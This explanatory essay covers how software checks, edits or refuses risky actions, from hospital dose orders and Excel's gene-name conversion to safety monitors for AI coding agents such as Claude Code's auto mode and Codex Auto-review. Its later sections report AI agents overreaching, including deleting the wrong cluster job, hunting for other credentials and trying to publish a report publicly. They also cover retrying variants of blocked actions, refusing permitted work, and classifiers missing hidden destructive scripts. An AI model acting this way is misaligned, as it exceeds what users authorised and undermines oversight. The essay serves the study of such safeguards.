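The pharmacist in San Francisco effectively returned the order to the doctor and explained why. This is normally cautious, because it leaves the decision with the person responsible. But the doctor then had to enter the dose again, and the error happened then. If the pharmacist had changed the order to one tablet and the software had shown the doctor the change, the doctor wouldn't have had to type anything.

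Some hospitals do allow small edits of this kind. A Nebraska Medicine policy lists antibiotics whose doses the software rounds when a doctor orders them. If rounding is appropriate but the software hasn't done it, the pharmacist may round to within 10% of the original dose. A doctor who wants an exact amount can specify "no dose rounding".

A 10% limit might not have covered the boy's order. A pharmacist could have rounded the dose to 160 milligrams only if the original order had been between about 145 and 178 milligrams. Outside that range, the pharmacist would still have had to contact the doctor, and the same accident could have followed.

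The limit does have a major advantage over retyping because it caps the error. At worst, a pharmacist who rounds the wrong order moves the dose 10% away from what the doctor wanted. Retyping has no such cap, and here it produced a dose 38½ times too large. So rounding could be safer even if pharmacists made rather more mistakes when rounding than doctors make when retyping.

But the policy limits only how much an edit can change the dose. If a pharmacist had applied it to the order for 38½ tablets, rounding to 39 would have changed the dose by only 1.3%, well within the limit, and the boy would have received slightly more. The policy keeps the edit from doing much harm, but hospitals need a separate check for orders that were already dangerous.

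A comparison with the boy's usual dose would have been a better safeguard. Wachter says everyone knew the boy took one tablet at a time at home. A warning that the new order was 38½ times that amount would have been hard to misread, although the doctor and the pharmacist might have dismissed it along with the other warnings. A hard stop for any order above, say, ten times the usual dose would have been more reliable, and few patients would need an exception.

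Asking the doctor to confirm the number would probably not have worked. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that makes the doctor retype an out-of-range dose before the order can proceed. Its developers wanted to catch typing errors, and they thought a doctor asked for a reason instead might justify the override without correcting a mistyped dose. But the doctor in San Francisco hadn't mistyped anything. If asked to repeat the number, she would have typed 160 again, still believing it meant milligrams. Asking her to type the total of 6,160 milligrams, or the number of tablets, would have been much more likely to expose the mistake.

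There are also good reasons to send an order back. A pharmacist may not know why the doctor chose a particular dose. A patient with a new infection might need more than the usual amount, and a pharmacist who changed the order to match the home dose would undertreat the infection. If the edit were disclosed, the doctor could reverse it, but only if she read the notice, and doctors who ignore warnings may well ignore notices too.

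A single accident can't show which method is safer on average. Doctors presumably re-enter many orders correctly, but those cases rarely get written about. A hospital could compare how often large errors occur in orders that doctors retyped and in orders that pharmacists adjusted, but it would need many orders because such errors are rare.

A combination of the two might be better than either. The pharmacist could prepare the corrected order, and the software could hold it until the doctor approved it with one click, so she wouldn't have to retype it. If she approved it without reading, the boy would still get the 160 milligrams that the pharmacist had entered, so inattention would be much less dangerous. The order would be delayed while it waited for approval, as with any escalation.

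### What made some edits safer than others

Penn's switch to generics met three conditions that seem to make an edit reasonably safe. The health system had agreed beforehand on a narrow rule that required the replacement to be equivalent to the original. The "dispense as written" box on the prescription form made the rule visible. The doctor could restore the original immediately by ticking that box.

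The edits that went wrong each lacked at least one of these. In North Carolina, the rule was narrow and the doctor was shown the swap, but the original order would be restored only if somebody acted days later. The Pennsylvania antibiotic order could have been renewed at any time, but evidently nobody noticed that it was about to end. In San Francisco, the software's handling of units was broad, because it could multiply a dose by the patient's weight.

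This evidence is fairly weak because no study varied the conditions one at a time. Taking a generic by mistake also rarely matters, so the generic switch might have looked just as safe even if it had been badly designed. The comparison between Kang's alert and North Carolina's comes closest to testing a single condition, and it suggests that hospitals can prevent many errors by prompting staff at the right moment to reverse a temporary change.

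The software also has to make a change easy to notice, not just show it somewhere on a screen. In San Francisco, the software issued warnings about the dose, and Levitt could see the tablets in front of her. A notice comparing the new dose with the old one in tablets would have made the mistake much more obvious than a unit next to a number did.

Temporary edits need particular care because they can be correct at first and become wrong later. North Carolina's swaps were usually reasonable during the hospital stay, and the damage came from leaving them in place or reversing them badly. A check on an AI agent could cause the same problem by redirecting a command from a live database to a test copy. This might be sensible while the agent is experimenting, but if nothing switches the command back, the agent could finish the task on the copy and leave the live database unchanged. The system that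 makes a temporary edit should therefore record the original and restore it, or ask someone to, when the reason for the edit has passed.

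## Software that rewrites actions, and what a correct edit must preserve

Switching patients to generic drugs worked well partly because a generic does the same job as the brand. Computer scientists developed a more exact version of this condition for monitors, programs that watch another program and step in before it does something forbidden. In *Edit automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described four kinds of monitor and defined what it means for a monitor to change a program's behaviour correctly.

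### Four kinds of monitor

Suppose company policy requires a log entry before each payment, and an agent that pays the company's invoices proposes to pay a supplier without making one. The outcome depends on what the monitor can do.

| Monitor | What it can do | What happens to the unlogged payment |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | The agent stops, and the remaining invoices go unpaid |
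| Suppression automaton | Halt the program or drop single actions | The payment doesn't go out, and the agent moves on to the next invoice |
| Insertion automaton | Halt the program or add actions | The monitor writes the log entry, and the payment goes out |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Any of the above, or a different payment replaces the original |

An automaton is a simple mathematical machine that reads actions one at a time and stores the information it needs, such as which payments already have log entries. An edit automaton can replace an action by dropping it and adding another. None of the four types of automaton refers decisions to a person or gives the program a reason for them.

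A monitor that can only halt an agent can enforce only rules that the agent breaks at a definite moment, such as "never pay without a log entry". It can't enforce a rule that the agent must pay for everything it orders, because halting the agent after an order leaves the order unpaid. An edit automaton can enforce that rule by holding the order back until the agent tries to pay, then releasing the order and the payment together. If the agent never pays, the supplier never receives the order.

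Having the monitor hold an action only works if the agent can continue without the result. An agent that needs an order number before it can pay would be stuck unless the monitor invented one.

### Soundness and transparency

A monitor is sound if whatever finally runs obeys the policy. It is transparent if behaviour that already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning. Let $\sigma$ be the sequence of actions that the program proposes, $M(\sigma)$ the sequence that runs after the monitor has dealt with it, and $P$ the set of sequences that obey the policy. Then

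$$\text{soundness: } M(\sigma) \in P \text{ for every } \sigma$$

$$\text{transparency: if } \sigma \in P, \text{ then } M(\sigma) \cong \sigma$$

where $\cong$ stands for "means the same as". A monitor that never steps in is transparent but usually not sound. A monitor that halts every program immediately is sound, as long as doing nothing obeys the policy, but it is useless.

An edit can be sound, meaning the result obeys the policy, without being transparent, meaning it preserves the effect of actions that already obeyed the policy. Suppose the policy allows an agent to delete a file only after backing it up, and a monitor enforces this by turning every deletion into a move to the trash folder. No deletion runs, so the agent can't break the policy. But suppose the agent copies a large video to another machine and then deletes the original because the disk is full, which the policy allows.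 The monitor moves the video to the trash instead, so the disk stays full and the agent's next step fails.

A better monitor would leave the deletion unchanged if a backup existed, and otherwise make a backup first. This monitor is both sound and transparent, but unlike the cruder one, it has to keep track of every backup.

Whether the cruder edit changes the meaning depends on what the user wanted. If the user only wanted a tidier folder, moving the video to the trash is as good as deleting it. Whoever defines $\cong$ has to make that judgment, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

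Transparency also depends on the check's false positive rate. If the check wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, the monitor will edit that 5%, and it is transparent only if all those edits preserve the actions' meaning.

A monitor that meets both conditions can still make a bad edit. Transparency protects only behaviour that was already acceptable, so the monitor can replace a forbidden action with anything the policy allows. In the earlier branches example, the check replaced a command to delete branches on the shared server with one that deleted the local branches. If the policy forbids only unapproved deletions on the server, that edit is sound, and it is transparent because it changes only a forbidden command. Yet it could destroy work that nobody had uploaded. A good edit must therefore also keep as much as possible of what the user was trying to achieve and do no new damage.

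### Shields that limit choices and shields that replace them

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of the errors can be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed two kinds of shield to prevent these errors. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

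Building either kind of shield requires a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. For example, a rule might forbid closing a valve within three seconds of opening it. Software then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always responds in the worst possible way. It finds the situations from which the agent can always stay safe, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those situations.

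This lets a shield plan ahead. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, while driving on still looks harmless, so a check that judged each action only by its immediate result would step in too late. The shield also forbids only actions that could endanger safety. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement minimum interference, and it closely resembles transparency.

With a preemptive shield, the agent chooses from the safe actions itself, so nobody has to guess which one it would have preferred. A post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it, which requires a guess whenever more than one safe replacement exists. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two on simulated control problems such as cruise control and an oil pump, and reported that agents with preemptive shields performed better. A likely reason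 is that an agent can learn the best strategy within limits it knows, but can't rely on its own plan if its choices keep being changed afterward.

A post-posed shield can also leave the agent dependent on it. If the agent receives full reward whenever the shield replaces a dangerous choice, training does not discourage that choice, so removing the shield later would be risky.

Both kinds of shield need a formal model of the environment, which is much easier to obtain for a game than for office work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically, so the user doesn't have to write or even read it. But its demonstrations use grid worlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square while avoiding lava or a pursuer. The program behind the board already determines the result of every move, so software can turn that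 program into a model.

No comparable program exists for a request like "clean up old branches". A shield would need a formal definition of when somebody still needs a branch, and a model of everything a shell command could do, including starting other programs. Developers can formalize narrow rules, such as a limit on payments to new recipients, but these cover only harms that someone anticipated and could define precisely.

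### AgentSpec: hand-written rules for agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules for agents built on language models. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule might check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm.

A rule can trigger one of four responses. The software can stop the task (a final block), ask the user (an escalation), tell the agent that it is about to break a rule and have it plan a different action (a returned block), or run an action that the rule's author chose in advance. The last is the closest to an edit.

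The researchers tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a self-driving system. The examples from the three areas use different responses, so the results don't show which response works best.

The coding test relied on escalation. The agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. Acting as the user, the researchers reviewed the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless, so about 83% of the flags were correct.

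The rules did not flag the other 89 programs. According to the researchers, 58 of those fell into two categories in which the agent had written code without the flaw the instruction asked for. If all of the remaining 31 were dangerous, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of more than 90%. But the test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt valid work. On ordinary tasks, where dangerous programs are much rarer, far fewer than 83% of the flags would be right.

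The robot test did include harmless tasks, and the robot's success rate on them fell from 58.6% without the rules to 54.3% with them, a relative drop of about 7%. Without the rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, and with them it carried out none. One rule, which covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases, stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that wasn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants.

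Only the driving test clearly involved edits. For example, when a vehicle ahead came within 10 metres, a rule changed the distances at which the car would follow, yield and overtake. The car obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the researchers reused rules written for the same scenarios in an earlier project. Driving also suits edits unusually well. The software already measures the relevant distances, and a rule can make the car more cautious by changing a number, whereas an email about to reach the wrong person has no similar setting to adjust.

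Writing rules by hand takes effort, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, 96% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous actions.

One of o1's mistakes shows that a rule can be sound without being transparent. Given a vague requirement not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring. This kept the robot from spilling water on a laptop, but also from watering a plant. Another of o1's rules made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule had it slow down, follow or overtake smoothly. A sudden stop can itself cause an accident, so an edit that satisfies one rule may create a danger that no rule covers.

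### When a second model corrects the agent

A second model can judge actions for which nobody has written a rule. Trusted editing comes from AI control, a field that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that might be trying to cause harm. Most studies of correction from 2025 and 2026 instead concern agents that make mistakes or that a user or attacker leads astray, so their results may not apply to an agent that deliberately works around the correction.

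These studies need to report completed tasks as well as safety, because an agent can be very safe by doing almost nothing. In one condition of *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), the researchers deliberately inverted the safety feedback that a guardrail gave to agents. An agent running on Gemini-3.7-Flash then scored 100% for safety but completed fewer than 5% of its tasks. With feedback from a sandbox, an isolated environment for trying out actions, it scored 82% for safety and completed 90% of its tasks.

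Several recent systems correct the agent's reasoning and let the agent choose a new action. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. If an agent decides to change a file's permissions without checking what the file is, MirrorGuard rewrites that thought so that the agent checks first. The researchers trained the corrector in a text-only simulation, where a mistaken deletion removes no real files.

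On UI-TARS, an agent from ByteDance, MirrorGuard reduced the share of unsafe outcomes from 66.5% to 13.0%, while a leading alternative reduced it only to 53.9%. MirrorGuard wrongly refused 5.1% of harmless tasks on average, compared with 22.2% for conventional monitoring. An unsafe rate of 13% is still far too high for an agent with access to important files. The false refusal rate also excludes any harmless tasks that the agent accepted but did badly after a mistaken correction.

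In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured task completion more directly. They built sets of matching tasks and separately varied how risky a task looked and whether the agent was allowed to do it. Agents often erred by being too cautious. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 avoided forbidden actions in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky.

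The researchers then added a small model that revises the agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten agents, completion of permitted but risky-looking tasks rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and all ten improved. Safety on the forbidden tasks rose by an average of 5.4 points, although it fell for two agents. Correction can therefore improve both safety and the completion of permitted work if the agent was misjudging which actions it was allowed to take. However, the environments were simulated, and the corrector may do less well where the evidence about permissions is less clear.

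A correction can also derail an agent that was doing fine. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple condition for when stepping in partway through a task is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, $r$ the share of those that a correction rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful tasks that a correction ruins. If the system corrects every task, the change in the success rate is

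$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. Suppose corrections rescue 20% of failing tasks and ruin 10% of successful ones. For an agent that fails half its tasks, they raise the success rate by 5 percentage points. For an agent that fails 30%, they lower it by 1 point. The same corrector can therefore help a weak agent and harm a better one.

With more accurate predictions of which tasks will fail, the system interrupts fewer good runs, but its corrections don't improve. The paper estimates that even perfect prediction would raise success by at most 4 to 8 points. These figures concern ordinary task failures. Completing slightly fewer tasks might be acceptable if it prevents a rare disaster.

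The harm from rewriting may also depend on what the system rewrites. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), rewriting the content of a model's answers reduced their usefulness by 22.3%, while checking an agent's tool calls had no measurable effect on task completion. Agents completed 70.2% of tasks without a guardrail and 71.3% with checks and feedback. But they attempted only 31 revised plans in the 1,600 tests with feedback, so even if every revision had ruined a task, completion would have fallen by only about two percentage points. The result shows that checks have little effect on completion when they rarely lead to revisions, but the revisions themselves could still have been harmful.

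*AgentGuard* (2026) counted gains and losses run by run for a coding agent. Reviewers found 129 safety gains, but 55 runs lost valid work. The main remaining problem was that agents gave up on feasible tasks after a guardrail intervened. In seven runs, the guardrails introduced a harmful behaviour that had not occurred without them, so corrections need checking too.

Sometimes an agent leaves out a necessary step, so no single action is wrong and there is nothing to block. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) tested a guard model that checks a coding agent's work for missing safety steps and reports them to the agent, at most once per task. The number of solutions that passed the security tests more than doubled, while the number that worked stayed nearly the same. Most of the gains came from solutions that already worked but were insecure. The guard works roughly like an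 insertion automaton, except that the agent adds the missing step itself and can fit it to the rest of the code.

### How Excel turned genes into dates

Microsoft Excel silently converts text that looks like a date into a date. This is one of the few silent edits that have left enough evidence to count the damage. The conversion saves time and keeps the meaning when someone types "MAR1" into a calendar. But when a geneticist enters the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1, Excel replaces them with the dates "2-Sep" and "1-Mar".

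Researchers first described Excel's conversion of gene names in 2004. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, then looked for it in the supplementary files of papers that 18 journals published between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. The affected files contained 23,861 conversions, or about 24 per file.

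Five years later, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. The rise from 19.6% doesn't show that the problem was getting worse, because the later study covered many more journals and also searched for five-digit numbers, which the earlier one had not. Excel stores a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so a converted gene name can end up as a number that doesn't look like a date. In the later study, the share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33% every year, with no visible effect from the publicity that followed the 2016 paper.

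Careful people kept missing the errors. In several files, Ziemann and colleagues found converted gene names in the first few lines, where readers might have noticed them. Prestigious journals had more affected papers than others, probably because their papers came with more and longer gene lists. Abeysooriya and colleagues partly blamed the software because it converts names without notifying the user. Without a notification, a user can easily miss a converted name among thousands of correct rows.

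Many errors were repairable because the same row often contained another identifier for the gene. But 166 of the 987 affected files in the 2016 study (17%) contained nothing else that would let a reader recover the original names. Excel would have avoided this loss by keeping the original text alongside the date.

The percentages show how often a silent edit got past authors, reviewers and editors, but neither study measured how much the errors mattered. A paper counts as affected even if only one name in a long list is wrong, and some researchers argue that such errors rarely change a paper's conclusions.

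Scientists eventually renamed the genes. HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), from the committee that approves human gene names, explains that the committee first tried to teach people to change Excel's settings, but gave up because it couldn't reach everyone who used Excel for gene lists. During 2019 it renamed MARCH1 to MARCHF1, SEPT1 to SEPTIN1 and DEC1 to DELEC1, along with the other genes in the affected families. Vice's *Scientists Rename Human Genes So Microsoft Excel Spreadsheets Don't Get Confused* put the total at about 27 genes.

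The errors continued after the renaming because papers and databases with the old names were still in use, and many other species still had genes with names that looked like dates. *Gene Updater*, a 2022 paper describing a tool that repairs the names, cited a count of roughly 50 to 100 affected articles a month.

In October 2023, Microsoft made an option to switch off Excel's conversion widely available, almost two decades after researchers first described the problem, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess up*. Excel can also warn users before it converts data in a text file they are opening and offer to open the file unchanged, according to Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*. The warning discloses an edit that would otherwise be silent, but users receive it only if they have ticked a box.

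Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions* explains that the conversion remains on by default. A researcher who doesn't know that Excel changes gene names has no reason to look for the setting that turns it off. HGNC renamed the genes because of much the same problem.

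## An AI coding agent whose risky commands are refused and returned

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, makes most of those decisions. The classifier reads a proposed action and either lets it run or refuses it. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Auto mode therefore uses a returned block, with escalation to a person as a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now normally start in auto mode.

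Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for agents that go too far while trying to do what the user asked. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

### Which actions reach the classifier

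Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows actions that only read or search, along with most edits to files inside the project folder. Developers can usually review and undo those edits later because they keep earlier versions of the files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

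There are a few exceptions. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let the agent run anything, such as one that approves every Python command. Changes to certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. A command to delete something as important as the user's home folder is normally escalated straight to the user, without going through the classifier. In the terminal, Claude Code refuses the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes.

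Letting project edits through saves time, but an agent can do damage with edits as well as commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests for work on servers and deployments. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 36.8% of those were project edits that bypassed the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. In the cleanup tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped.

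### What the user authorized

The classifier is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not given permission to make changes.

Anthropic's configuration guide sets out how the classifier should weigh its rules against the user's wishes:

1. Hard rules block an action whatever the user says.
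2. Soft rules block destructive or risky actions that a user might legitimately want.
3. Listed exceptions override the soft rules.
4. A user's explicit request also overrides a soft rule, but only if it describes the exact action.

A force-push overwrites the shared history of a branch. A user authorizes one by asking for it specifically, as in "force-push this branch", not by telling the agent to "clean up the repo". That approval normally covers one force-push, so the agent can't treat it as permission for the next.

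Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction, even if the agent decides the reason for it no longer applies. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction. A user who needs a firm ban has to put it in the settings.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach. A version that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

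Because the results are hidden, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent found a detail in a search or made it up, as when the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts. For instance, when the agent proposes a command that could discard unsaved work in a project, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

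### What the second stage gains and loses

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions need only the first stage, which keeps cost and delay low.

Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for the two together:

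| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged. It can clear those actions but can't catch new ones, so it can only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate. On real overreach, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, but the size of this effect is uncertain because the increase amounts to only five or six of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full system could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

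How Anthropic found the cases could also make the classifier look better than it is. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. A classifier may well miss a larger share of that overreach.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 checked actions are harmful. The first stage alone would stop about 9 of them and wrongly refuse about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about 8 and wrongly refuse about 40. Adding the second stage would therefore prevent about 810 wrong refusals but let through about one more harmful action. Only about one in six of the remaining refusals would be correct.

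In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated that as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Vague requests make consent especially hard to judge, and the classifier did much worse on them in Ji and colleagues' test than it did in Anthropic's results. Even among the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and refused 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different kind of work. Their requests all left the target, scope or risk unclear, so 70.3% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary sessions. The result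 does suggest that a user who names the exact branch or file gets considerably more protection than one who doesn't.

Both sets of results date from March and April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added many rules, so current rates may be quite different.

### After a refusal

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent also receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier refused, and the user was asked what to do next.

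Some refusals are easy to resolve. For example, a delete command may name its target with a variable, a placeholder whose value appears elsewhere. If the classifier can't see that value, it refuses the command because it can't tell what would be deleted. The agent can then repeat the command with the full path written out, so that the classifier can see the target.

In most sessions, though, the only reason the agent receives is the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The name may be enough when the problem is obvious, but it doesn't identify which part of a long command was wrong.

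Wrong refusals are common over a long session, even at a false positive rate of 0.4%. If a session contains 200 harmless actions that the classifier checks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is

$$1-(1-0.004)^{200} \approx 0.55.$$

According to Anthropic, an agent that is wrongly refused has to retry only once and usually finds another way. If each wrong refusal ended the session, auto mode would be nearly useless for long tasks. The agent gets the refusal at once and carries on working, whereas a clinician in the Philadelphia hospitals had to remember to phone the pharmacy.

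Real errors probably cluster, because a classifier that wrongly refuses a command is likely to refuse similar ones. Wrong refusals would then be concentrated in fewer sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, right or wrong. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, wrong refusals alone would produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may simply be short, or the classifier may have improved since March.

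A retry causes little disruption only if the agent finds a correct alternative and doesn't skip the step without saying so. Claude Code makes a skipped step easier to notice by notifying the user of a refusal and keeping a list from which the user can approve a retry. But auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so a user who isn't watching may not learn of a problem until the end.

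### When refusals pile up

If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user to approve the next action. Auto mode resumes once the user approves it. This limits how many times an agent can try different versions of a forbidden action until the classifier allows one.

The limit of twenty total refusals is practical only because the second stage reduces false positives. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit after about 5,000 checked actions. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, it would reach the limit after about 235, and users would face the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to prevent.

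An unattended run may have nobody to ask, so in March Anthropic ended such runs once they reached either limit. Under the current rules, the refused action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working, so an overnight job can continue after several mistaken refusals in a row. The drawback is that there is no longer a cap on attempts, and an agent that can't complete a necessary step may spend hours on work that depends on that step.

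A user's approval can't override every refusal. The classifier is designed never to approve data exfiltration, the unauthorized sending of code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Administrators can add their own hard rules to the classifier. For actions that must never run, Anthropic instead recommends rules that block a command before it reaches the classifier, because the classifier can make mistakes.

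### Commands that look harmless

Many projects include small programs for routine jobs such as deleting temporary files. A command that runs one of these programs looks the same whether the program deletes temporary files or the entire source code. The classifier is supposed to judge what a command really does. It can read the program's code if the agent wrote the program during the session, but often can't if the program was already there.

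For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a program that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier refused the necessary command in 3.9% of the harmless twins.

They then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives a model a short report. If the model rejects the changes, Caper undoes them and tells the agent why. Harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and wrong refusals fell to 2.0% of the twins. On SABER, another team's broader set of 682 risky tasks, the share that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

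Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the results don't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. They also designed the hidden-harm tasks to expose this weakness. But the weakness doesn't depend much on which model is used, because no model can read a program that isn't in its input.

Making the check stricter would not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues ran their system without the report of effects, it wrongly refused 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it refused 1.0%, and harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The report reduced both kinds of error, while the second stage of auto mode trades one for the other. But a trial run can't cover everything. Caper can undo changes only inside the copy, so it has to cut off network access, and a program may behave differently when it runs again.

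Caper's refusals also named the harmful effect. In one example, a deployment program overwrote a source file. When told this, the agent copied the files to their destination itself and left the source intact. In Claude Code, Caper prevented harm in 93.1% of the dangerous tasks, but agents safely completed only 40.2% of them. These tasks were unusually hard to complete safely because the program the user had asked for was itself dangerous.

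### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

Anthropic said in March that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, such as the servers and databases that a company's customers depend on. It repeated that advice in August when it made auto mode the default, although its study had found that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people answering prompts did. The finding and the advice are compatible because those people may not have been reviewing carefully.

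Some users already review certain actions themselves. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who uses auto mode for most work but checks each command by hand when he changes live infrastructure. Engineers at two other companies, the self-driving firm Nuro and Garner Health, require their own approval before the agent communicates with other people. A message to a colleague is hard to take back, and a classifier can't easily judge whether it is what the user would have wanted to say.

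Outside testers have also looked for ways past auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, but it still missed some attacks in a later round of testing. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation that it can resist instructions planted by attackers.

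### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that by default lets it edit project files but not use the network. It can run commands freely inside the sandbox but needs approval to do anything outside it. Auto-review sends the approval request to a second agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without Auto-review, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

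The table sets the two designs side by side, using OpenAI's *Auto-review* for the details of Codex.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching and most project edits | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages and agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| After a refusal | Agent looks for a safer path | Agent finds a much safer path or asks the user |
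| Refusals that trigger a stop | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

OpenAI's reviewer can therefore see where a job number came from, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It is also exposed to the explanations and planted instructions that Anthropic hides. Hiding them worked better in Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI uses a different model and different instructions, so the result may not apply to its reviewer.

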